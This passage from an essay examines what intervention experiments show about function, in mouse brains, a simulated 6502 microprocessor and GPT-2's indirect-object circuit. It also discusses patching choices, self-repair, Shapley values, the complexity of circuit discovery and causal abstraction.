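Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, defend the phrase, which geneticists have long used. A convention does little harm if everyone understands it, and few readers will take "sufficient" to mean that a mouse can cry without lungs. But even a reader who understands the phrase doesn't learn from it what the circuit does. Gomez-Marin, in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, argues that these experiments establish counterfactual dependence: in the conditions of the experiment, the behaviour would have been different if the circuit's activity had been different. Gomez-Marin argues that it is misleading to present this as an explanation of behaviour.

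That is still worth knowing, because it distinguishes a neuron that influences a choice from one that only fires along with it. The finding is more informative when the effect matches what the neurons respond to. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes an experiment in which monkeys sorted sounds into categories. Stimulating cells in one auditory area pushed the monkeys' answers towards the category associated with the cells' preferred frequency, but stimulating cells in another auditory area did not. A general disturbance might have made the monkeys less accurate, but it probably would not have pushed their answers in the direction predicted from the recordings.

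### Six functions for the dentate gyrus

The false-fear experiment also produced a specific effect, but it doesn't show that the dentate gyrus stores memories. Mace counts at least six functions that fit the results. The dentate gyrus might store the whole memory or only part of it. It might hold an index to a memory stored in the cortex, keep similar memories apart, or complete a memory from a fragment. Or it might only regulate another area that does one of these things. The dentate gyrus could have more than one of these functions, since parts of brains often contribute to several processes, as parts of networks may too. But Mace notes that storing a memory is incompatible with holding an index to one stored elsewhere, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two functions.

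Signals reach the dentate gyrus after other areas have processed them, and they pass through more areas before the mouse freezes. To isolate what the dentate gyrus adds, an experimenter would have to hold activity in the other areas fixed, which nobody can yet do.

Mace recommends what she calls subtractive analysis, in which researchers start with a few candidate functions and eliminate some by varying one thing at a time, such as the task or the group of neurons. For example, Brian Bernier and colleagues asked in 2017 whether the dentate gyrus helps mice form fear memories or retrieve them. Mice needed it during training, but silencing it later, in the place where they had received shocks, didn't stop them from retrieving the memory. It therefore seemed to help with forming the memories but not with retrieving them.

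The researchers then added a second place that was similar but harmless, and let some of the mice visit it before training. With the dentate gyrus silenced, mice that had not visited the harmless place before training froze more there than normal mice did. Mice that had visited it froze less than normal where they had been shocked. If silencing only blocked the fear memory, no group should have frozen more than normal. Bernier and colleagues concluded that the mice were confusing the two places, and that the dentate gyrus helps tell similar places apart during retrieval.

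This claim is much more precise than "involved in memory", and the evidence for it is better. But the researchers could only use the experiment to choose among functions that somebody had already proposed. Those functions came from earlier research and from what the researchers wanted to explain. The researchers also had to assume that freezing measures memory, although a mouse may also fail to freeze because it can't perceive its surroundings properly or can't express fear. Mace thinks some reliance on background research is unavoidable because nobody can observe a function directly. Tonegawa's group looked for stored memories in the dentate gyrus because earlier work had reported them there, and that work also guided how they interpreted their results.

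*A Bayesian context fear learning algorithm/automaton* discusses two experiments that together make it harder to conclude that mice need the dentate gyrus during training. In one, mice learned with the dentate gyrus suppressed but had it working again at the test, and they showed less fear than normal. In the other, researchers blocked its output during both learning and testing, and the mice showed roughly normal fear. If mice couldn't form the memory without the dentate gyrus, they should have shown less fear than normal in both experiments. The deficit in the first may instead come from learning in one brain state and recalling in another.

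Neuroscientists still disagree about the dentate gyrus's role in memory retrieval. Carretero-Guillén, Treviño and colleagues (2024) titled their paper *Dentate gyrus is needed for memory retrieval*. Coelho, Mocle and colleagues (2024), in *Dentate gyrus ensembles gate context-dependent neural states and memory retrieval*, propose a different kind of role, in which groups of neurons in the region control brain states that depend on the animal's surroundings and favour the memories that belong to those surroundings. The problem extends beyond this region. Lewis, Calipari and Siciliano (2021), in *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior*, complain that researchers often use similar tests to support very different conclusions about what circuits do.

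### A microprocessor as a test animal

Better tools may one day give neuroscientists the control over the rest of the brain that Mace says they lack. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience's methods to a system where they already had that control, the MOS 6502 chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They used a simulation that reproduced the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire. They treated the chip as the animal, and its three "behaviours" were starting up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

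Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and then fetches the next. To carry out an addition, for example, it sends two numbers to a circuit that adds them. That circuit consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A successful analysis should have led towards this description.

Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected some games but not others. Transistors form simple circuits such as adders, which any program can use, so a transistor that matters for only one of these games may well matter for a fourth. A researcher who called a few of the 385 "Donkey Kong transistors" would therefore be wrong about their function. The other methods also found patterns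 without revealing how the chip works.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct connection with brightness |
| Averaging activity within a region, as brain scans do | Rhythms that differ between regions and look like those of brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
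| Testing whether one region's past activity predicts another's | Some real influences, such as that of the registers, which hold numbers, on the accumulator, which holds results | The accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip uses these signals to process information |

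Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect that methods which fail on the chip will work better on a brain. They accept that neurons are analogue and far more complicated than transistors, that brains do much more in parallel, and that brains evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. But many of the differences between the two should make the chip easier to understand. It has only one type of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and they could measure and change anything in it.

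That reply overlooks how the chip differs from a brain. The chip is a general-purpose machine, and Donkey Kong and Space Invaders differ in the program it reads from memory. The researchers damaged only the chip, so a part that served a single game would have been very surprising. Brains don't divide as cleanly into hardware and program, and some of their parts do seem to specialise, such as the ring that tracks a fly's heading. Researchers may learn more from lesions to parts like that. The experiment shows that standard methods can lead researchers to infer functions that don't exist, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in brains.

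The choice of behaviours made the task even harder because starting a game uses many of the chip's abilities at once. Jonas and Kording think the lesions could have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. For example, damage to the adder would have been much easier to recognise if the processor had only been adding. Mace similarly blames many failures to separate candidate functions on tasks that are too simple and standardised, and wants researchers to vary them more. But finding a behaviour that requires only one of an animal's abilities is extremely hard, and perhaps impossible.

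## What does intervening on a network component show?

Isolating one ability is much easier in a language model. Researchers write the test sentences themselves, so two sentences can differ by a single name, and they can change one component while holding every other at its normal value. Each experiment gives a number, which depends on several choices about how to run the experiment.

### Four choices behind one number

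Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an attention head matters for finishing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researcher can average the difference that patching the head makes over many sentences:

effect = average over sentences x of [m(x) − m(x with the head's output replaced by r)]

The researcher has to choose a behaviour (here, picking the right name), a measure m, a set of sentences and a replacement value r.

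Wang and colleagues mainly measured the logit difference, which is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's average was 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. But the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, because many other words could come next. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the task, presumably because it counts successes differently or uses other sentences. Whether a head seems to matter can also depend on the measure. A head that raises the scores of both names by 2 has no effect on the logit difference, but it makes the model much more likely to produce a name.

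Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". An average over the original sentences would have kept the information that a name was repeated, because every one of those sentences repeats a name. Setting the output to zero removes much more, including the information that a name should come next.

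Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the replacement value partly determines which task a circuit has to perform. If activations are replaced with zeros, the circuit must include the parts that determine that a name should come next, whereas if they are replaced with averages, it only has to determine which name. In Cummins's terms, the replacement value helps determine which capacity is being analysed, so two researchers who think they disagree about a head's function may be analysing different capacities.

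Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. They know exactly how it works because its weights come from a program rather than from training. One connection in it carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Patching in activity from another input therefore changes nothing, so the connection isn't part of the circuit by that test, but it is if the test is setting the connection to zero, which destroys the information about position. Earlier researchers had used the zero test to grade three automatic search methods that relied on patching, and concluded that the methods had missed part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues graded the methods by the patching test, and adapted two of them to search for connections, all three found the circuit perfectly.

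### The indirect-object circuit

"Mary" is the indirect object of the example sentence, and the task is known as indirect object identification. A simple procedure solves it: find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 heads carry out this procedure, and they found them by working backwards from the output with a technique called path patching:

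1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save all the activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence again with one head's output taken from the other version. Keep every other head at its original value, and record what a chosen later component would now receive.
3. Run it on the original sentence one last time, changing only what that later component receives, and measure the logit difference.

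This isolates the head's influence on the later component from any influence that passes through other heads.

| Group | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition, using what the previous token heads recorded |
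| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy names when the name movers are missing |

Path patching identified the S-inhibition heads as important, but it didn't reveal what they pass on to the name movers. They might pass on the repeated name itself, so that the name movers avoid "John" wherever it occurs, or they might pass on its position. To find out, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from sentences where only one of the two signals was correct. The results approximately fit the formula

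logit difference = 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

where a signal is +1 if it is the original one and −1 if it points to the wrong name. With the original signals, the logit difference was 3.55. Reversing only the name signal reduced it to 1.77, while reversing only the position signal brought it down to −0.99, so that the model preferred "John". The heads therefore send both signals, and position matters more. This is much better evidence about function than the discovery that the heads matter, because the two hypotheses predicted different results.

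Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the heads in C work normally and averages replace the output of all the others. If M is the full model and C the proposed circuit, the three tests are:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so that the circuit does about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit, so that the circuit and the model also respond alike to damage.
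- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)| is large, so that v makes a difference at least when the heads in K are missing.

The completeness test is meant to catch redundant components that a proposed circuit leaves out. If a model contains two copies of a circuit and needs only one, a researcher who finds one copy will get a perfect faithfulness score. If the researcher then removes that copy, the model still succeeds, which shows that the proposed circuit was incomplete.

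The difference in the faithfulness test was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. The circuit did well on completeness when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but badly when they searched for the most damaging sets. The worst discrepancy was 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference. The sets this search found usually mixed heads from several groups, and nobody has an interpretation of them. Every head passed the minimality test, though some had an effect of only about 1%.

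Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit with half as many heads, and it was about as faithful as the full one. The 87% figure is therefore almost no evidence for the functions of the other 13 heads, which include all the backup and negative name movers. Evidence for those functions has to come from the other two tests and from experiments on the heads themselves.

### How robust is the circuit?

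The 87% also depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. They described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. Scores were lower when they patched from single sentences rather than using averages, and when they replaced activity at every position rather than only the specified ones. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero. Miller and colleagues think these results would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident and might have led them to a different circuit. No two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared used the same method.

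The percentage of a model's logit difference that a circuit recovers depends on whether the averaging is done before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Both methods hide the variation between sentences, which Miller and colleagues found to be large.

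If the model works by discarding repeated names, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues added an extra sentence about Mary, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The prediction succeeded, but the model still did far better than the procedure would, since discarding both names leaves no answer.

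In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit by itself on sentences of this kind.

| Sentences | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

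The circuit outperformed the model on sentences that the circuit shouldn't have been able to solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit was tested. In the original sentences, only "John" occurs twice, so the circuit includes only the paths by which the second "John" reaches the heads that detect repetition. The test cuts all other paths, including those that would have carried the second "Mary" in the new sentences. The heads therefore detect only that "John" is repeated, and the circuit always gets the right answer.

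Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits for the changed sentences. The circuits they found contained every head of the original, in the same roles, plus some extra connections. The descriptions of individual heads have therefore held up better than the claim that together they discard repeated names, so a description of a circuit can be wrong even if it describes every part correctly.

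### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail at the task when they removed all three name movers, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two mostly follow "John". After the removal, the negative name movers also lowered the right name's score less, and one of them began to raise it.

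Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this kind of compensation by comparing two changes. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. After an ablation,

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this effect, called self-repair, in models of various sizes and families on ordinary text, especially for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

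Some of this compensation doesn't come from backup components at all. Before a model calculates its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number makes everything else in it count for more. If k is the old size divided by the new one, and later components don't change, then

change in score = (k − 1) × old score + k × change in direct effect

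Suppose the token's score was 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and k is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% increase in scale has made up for more than half of the 0.5 lost. Rushing and Nanda estimate that scaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. It would be odd to say that the division is *for* compensating for missing heads, because it would happen in the same way whatever made the stream smaller.

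An ablation may also have no effect because another component was already cancelling the part's output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) separates the two cases with a toy model in which a part passes on its input u, so that its output x equals u, and a second part adds f:

y = x + f

With erasure, the second part's output f is always −x, where x is the first part's output, so their sum y is 0 whether or not the first part works. With self-repair, f is 0 as long as x equals u, and becomes u when someone sets x to 0. If u is 3, y is 3 both before and after the ablation. Ablating the first part has no effect on y in either case, even though the first part produces all of y in the intact system with self-repair and contributes nothing to it with erasure. A researcher can tell these cases apart by looking at what the second part does before the ablation.

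Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent backups don't switch on when something fails. They studied how four language models judge statements to be true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened and then reversed the signal from these neurons, and measured how other parts' contributions to the verdict changed. A backup that switches on would stay the same for a while and then respond. Most contributions instead changed along a straight line:

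contribution = a + γλ

Here λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for a reversed one, while a and γ are fixed for each part. If a is 1 and γ is −2, the part contributes −1 in the intact model, working against the verdict. Without the signal, the part contributes +1. An ablation would make this change of 2 look like a repair, although the part has followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call parts with a negative γ counterweights. Of 81 parts, 68 reliably followed a linear rule of this kind, and 52 of those were counterweights. In the indirect-object circuit, they could test ten heads, and the seven that followed the rule were all counterweights.

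The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues selected parts whose weights connect them with words for truth and falsity. The mechanism may also be less simple in other models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Heads that had been suppressing the answer gradually stopped doing so, as one would expect of counterweights. Backup heads also contributed more, but not when the researchers cut only the direct connections from those ten heads. The backups must therefore respond at least partly to changes elsewhere in the model.

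Self-repair can also change as training continues. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that as researchers trained GPT-2 further on the indirect-object task, self-repair for one name-mover head grew steadily until the pattern shifted. The same ablation might therefore make a head look important in one saved copy of a model and unimportant in a later one.

If the counterweight account is right, "backup" can misdescribe a part's function. The word describes what the part does in a damaged model, but in an intact model the same part may suppress the answer. An analysis of how the intact model finishes the sentence should then describe the part as opposing the name movers. Whether the part is *for* compensation is a separate question. Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups come from dropout, a training practice that switches off parts of a network at random.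 If so, training may have favoured the backups because they compensate.

A component can contribute to a task even if removing it has little effect, and a large effect may reveal little about what the component does. The MLPs of GPT-2 small illustrate both points. In early tests, Wang and colleagues removed each of the twelve MLPs in turn, and the model still identified indirect objects well unless they removed the first one. When they removed all the others together, the model couldn't do the task at all, so the later MLPs must contribute something. The first MLP has a large effect, but nothing in that effect suggests that it identifies indirect objects. It may be doing something that every task needs, such as preparing the words for later layers.

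An intervention is more informative when its effect is specific. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* reports that removing about 2% of the channels in one layer of an image classifier made it much worse at recognising black widow spiders but hardly worse at anything else. This rules out general damage, but the channels might detect a spider's legs, its colour or the web behind it.

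### Dividing the credit between redundant parts

Suppose a network can do a task as long as it has at least one of two parts. Removing either part alone doesn't affect its performance, but removing both makes it fail. Someone who added up the effects of the single ablations would wrongly conclude that the two parts together contribute nothing.

One response is to average a part's contribution over many combinations of working and missing parts. In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule of this kind for dividing the winnings of a group of players. Applied to a network with n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

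φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orderings R of [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

V(S) is the network's performance when only the parts in S are working, where S contains the parts that come before part i in the ordering R. We add the parts one at a time, measure how much performance improves when we add part i, and average that improvement over every possible order.

Two parts can be added in two orders. Whichever is added first raises performance from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each part's contribution is ½, which is its Shapley value. The Shapley values of all the parts always add up to the difference between the whole network's performance and its performance with no parts. The Shapley value is the only method that guarantees this while also giving equal credit to interchangeable parts, giving none to parts that never make a difference, and making a part's credit for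 the summed performance on several tasks equal the sum of its credits on each.

This corrects the mistake that single ablations make, but it hides the fact that A and B are redundant:

| | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Performance lost by removing A | 0 | 1 |
| Performance lost by removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Performance with A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ |
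| Shapley value of B | ½ | ½ |

An engineer would want to know which network they had, since only the first can survive losing a part. The Shapley value also can't distinguish a B that always works alongside A from one that stays idle until A fails. The network performs the same in both cases for every combination of parts, so B gets ½ even if it has never contributed anything in normal use. The value measures what B adds across all combinations, most of which never occur in practice.

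Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, calculated Shapley values for three kinds of network. The simplest were small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In those with 200 hidden neurons trained with a penalty on large weights, removing the 40 neurons with the highest values reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 made no difference. In networks trained without the penalty, removing the top 40 left accuracy at 50%, because the computation was spread more evenly across neurons. Digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9, also tended to depend on the same neurons.

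The second network was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose 32 layers each contain eight "experts", sub-networks of which the model uses two for each token. Dixit and colleagues tested all 256 experts on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. In later layers, different experts mattered for the three tasks. But one expert in an early layer mattered for all three, and removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%. Removing all seven other experts in its layer had little effect. Because this expert matters for all three tasks, its large effect on naming capitals doesn't make it a capital-cities expert.

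Dixit and colleagues then removed experts according to their values for arithmetic and tested the model on school mathematics problems. It normally solved about 65% of them. Removing the lowest-ranked expert slightly improved its accuracy. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked one. Without the top 40, the model solved none of the problems. The values therefore predicted fairly well which experts the model needed for a related task that hadn't been used to calculate those values.

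The third network generated pictures of faces, and Dixit and colleagues calculated how much each of its parts contributed to every pixel. Removing a group of parts that contributed to teeth produced realistic faces with closed lips. When they also removed a group that contributed to eyes, the eyes turned into a strange dark patch. They suggest that closed lips are a natural substitute for a smile that shows teeth, whereas eyes have no natural substitute.

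Calculating these values takes a lot of computation. The number of ways to order 256 experts has 507 digits, so Dixit and colleagues used a random sample of 1,000 orderings, and the calculation for Mixtral still took almost nine days on one processor. They also acknowledge that the values measure what a part contributes but not how, and that individual values don't show which parts depend on or duplicate one another. Researchers must also still choose a replacement value. Dixit and colleagues set the outputs of neurons to zero, for example, and using averages instead might have ranked the neurons differently.

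### Searching for the smallest circuit

Testing every combination of parts would solve some of these problems, but it is rarely possible. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. Researchers therefore need a quicker way to find the smallest set that produces a behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, proved that if a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no fast method can always find that set.

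They asked whether a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of network, contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network. In one version of the problem, the outputs must match on a single input, and in the other, on every possible input. Both versions are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving either would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Most computer scientists believe no such methods exist, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

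In one proof, Adolfi and colleagues turn a puzzle about maps into a question about circuits. The puzzle, which is known to be NP-hard, is to choose as few towns as possible so that every road has a chosen town at one end or the other. For any map, they build a network with one neuron for each town, two for each road, and two more. If the map has E roads, the network has a working circuit of 2E + k + 2 neurons exactly when k towns are enough to cover every road. For example, three towns joined by three roads give a network of 11 neurons. Two towns are enough to cover those roads, so the smallest circuit has 10 neurons. Anyone who could quickly find the smallest circuit in every network could therefore quickly solve the puzzle for every map.

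Finding a circuit close to the smallest is hard too. Under the same conjecture, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage of its size a researcher chooses, however small. Under related conjectures, these limits also apply to fast methods that are allowed occasional mistakes. The theorems don't rule out looser guarantees, such as a circuit at most twice as large as the smallest.

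*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), extends the results to other searches. It is also intractable to find the smallest set of neurons whose ablation changes the output, or the smallest set that a researcher could patch to produce a given output. Both problems remain intractable even in networks with few layers. By contrast, it is easy to find "detectors", neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, because a computer can check each neuron separately.

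Adolfi and colleagues also describe a useful kind of circuit that a fast method can find. It reproduces the output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would break it. A simple way to look for one is to delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. Other neurons in the resulting circuit may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues think a popular automatic method, which removes components whenever doing so makes little difference, is well suited to finding such circuits, and that this is why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts.

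These results describe the worst case, and trained networks may have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the evidence so far is against it. Checking a proposed circuit is not always hard, since a researcher can run it on the test inputs and compare its outputs with the model's. But testing the circuit itself cannot rule out a smaller one elsewhere in the network.

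A circuit can be minimal, in the sense that every part of it is needed, without being the smallest. Suppose a network can do a task by either of two separate routes, one with five parts and one with two. Someone who finds the longer route will see the circuit fail whenever they remove a part, and may wrongly conclude that it is the smallest. Each of the five parts has a causal role in that route, but the network could do the task without any of them by using the shorter one. A network may also contain several circuits that tie for smallest.

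## Can one circuit fit several functional descriptions?

A researcher who has found a circuit still has to say what it computes. A complete record of inputs and outputs may not be enough to determine this, even for a very simple electronic part. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. "High" means 1.0 to 1.5 volts, and "low" means 0.2 to 0.7 volts.

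| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Low | High | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| High | Low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| High | High | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high means 1, the gate computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, the same gate computes OR, because the output is 1 whenever at least one input is. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave much the same example in about 1950. Swapping the labels changes 12 of the 16 possible gates with two binary inputs and one output into different gates. A NOT gate, which reverses its single input, is still a NOT gate after the swap, so there is no doubt about what it computes.

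### Wiring, meaning or use?

Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, settles whether the gate computes AND or OR. Dewhurst, in *Individuation Without Representation*, argues that a machine's physical properties are enough to identify the digits it works with. Fresco and colleagues object that if the exact voltages matter, an electrical AND gate doesn't compute the same function as one that runs on water pressure, or even as another electrical AND gate with a different voltage range. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) avoids this objection by relying on causal organisation, meaning how a system's states affect its later ones. On this view, an observer adds the labels, and "the labelling does not make the gate switch." *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses the same gate to argue instead that a system computes something only under an observer's interpretation.

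Others, such as Oron Shagrir and Mark Sprevak, appeal to what the voltages represent. Suppose the gate is part of a car, and a high input means that a door is closed. The gate can then be described as AND, because its output is high when both doors are closed, or as OR, because its output is low when at least one door is open. So fixing what each voltage represents doesn't always decide between the two descriptions.

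Piccinini looks to the system's immediate surroundings, such as the sensors that feed it and the machinery it drives. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, reply with Shagrir's example of a circuit that has three voltage levels and moves a robotic arm. Its output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. A medium output moves the arm a little, and a high output moves it further. If we count medium as high, the circuit computes OR, and if we count medium as low, it computes AND. Either way, high means 1 and the arm moves in the same way.

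Piccinini answers that systems usually perform the task that uses all their distinctions, so this circuit computes a function with three values. Fresco and colleagues doubt that this is always true, and look beyond the circuit to what the arm's movements are for. If only the large movement is useful, the circuit computes AND. This approach raises the same difficulties as the earlier accounts of function, including that selection does not settle exactly what a frog's detector is for.

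For interpretability research, swapping labels does little harm. If one person calls the first gate AND and another calls it OR, they still predict the same voltages, even after any intervention, and they can end the disagreement by stating how they label the voltages. A disagreement between two descriptions of a network about which intermediate results it calculates, or where, is more serious.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

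In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for disagreements of this kind in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

They searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible part of the network by itself and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. They then found an average of about 536 ways per circuit to assign a logic gate to each neuron that agreed with its activations, or 45,543 in all. In the algorithm-first search, they wrote down two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect matches in total.

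These totals exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit can often take in a harmless extra neuron and still work, and the result counts as another circuit. Redundant routes, like those behind self-repair, also give several working circuits that can all be real. And some of the algorithms differ only in their labels. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas, and four of them fitted. The two shortest were

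- (not both) and (at least one)
- not (both or neither)

The neuron that represents "not both" in the first formula represents "both" in the second, and "at least one" and "neither" share neurons in the same way. As with the AND/OR gate, the two formulas differ only in their labels. The other two formulas add a redundant check that at least one input is 1, and they also differ from each other only in their labels. The four algorithms therefore reduce to two, but the location remains ambiguous because either of two neurons can represent "at least one".

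Méloux and colleagues then varied the networks and how they trained them.

| Change | Circuit-first explanations | Algorithm-first explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Widening each hidden layer from 2 neurons to 5 | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| Learning several gates at once | Fewer, up to four gates | Fewer, up to four gates |
| Adding noise to the training inputs | Average rises from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change |
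| Training to a lower error | Little change once the error is fairly low | Slightly fewer algorithms at very low error |

In the experiment on size, no network had exactly one explanation by the circuit-first method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one by the algorithm-first method. More training didn't solve the problem, and even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

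The fall in the second row gives some hope for language models, which use the same parts for many tasks. But the fall levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that toy networks may be unrepresentative, but think anyone who expects the problem to vanish in large models has to show why.

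### Matching an algorithm to a network

The algorithm-first tests come from a theory called causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Their main example is a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The puzzle shows two pairs of things and asks whether the pairs are alike, in that both contain two matching things or both contain two different things. One algorithm for it has two intermediate variables:

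- B₁ is 1 if the first two things are the same, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if the last two things are the same, and 0 otherwise.
- The answer is "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

Now take a small network, adapted from theirs, whose four inputs are each 0 or 1. Its first hidden layer calculates

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)  
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)  
h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

and the rest of the network calculates

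y = max(0, |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)| − 0.99(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄))

where y = 0 means "yes". If the first two inputs are the same, h₁ and h₂ are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. We can therefore match B₁ to this pair of neurons, and B₂ to h₃ and h₄.

We can test the match by giving both systems the input 1, 0, 1, 1. The first two numbers differ and the last two match, so the algorithm outputs "no". The network also outputs "no", because y is 0.01. Next, we set B₁ to 1, as if the first two numbers matched, and the algorithm now outputs "yes". To make the corresponding change in the network, we replace h₁ and h₂ with their values from an input whose first two numbers do match. Those values are both 0. With this change, y is 0, so the network also outputs "yes".

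The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if this works for every intervention of the relevant kind:

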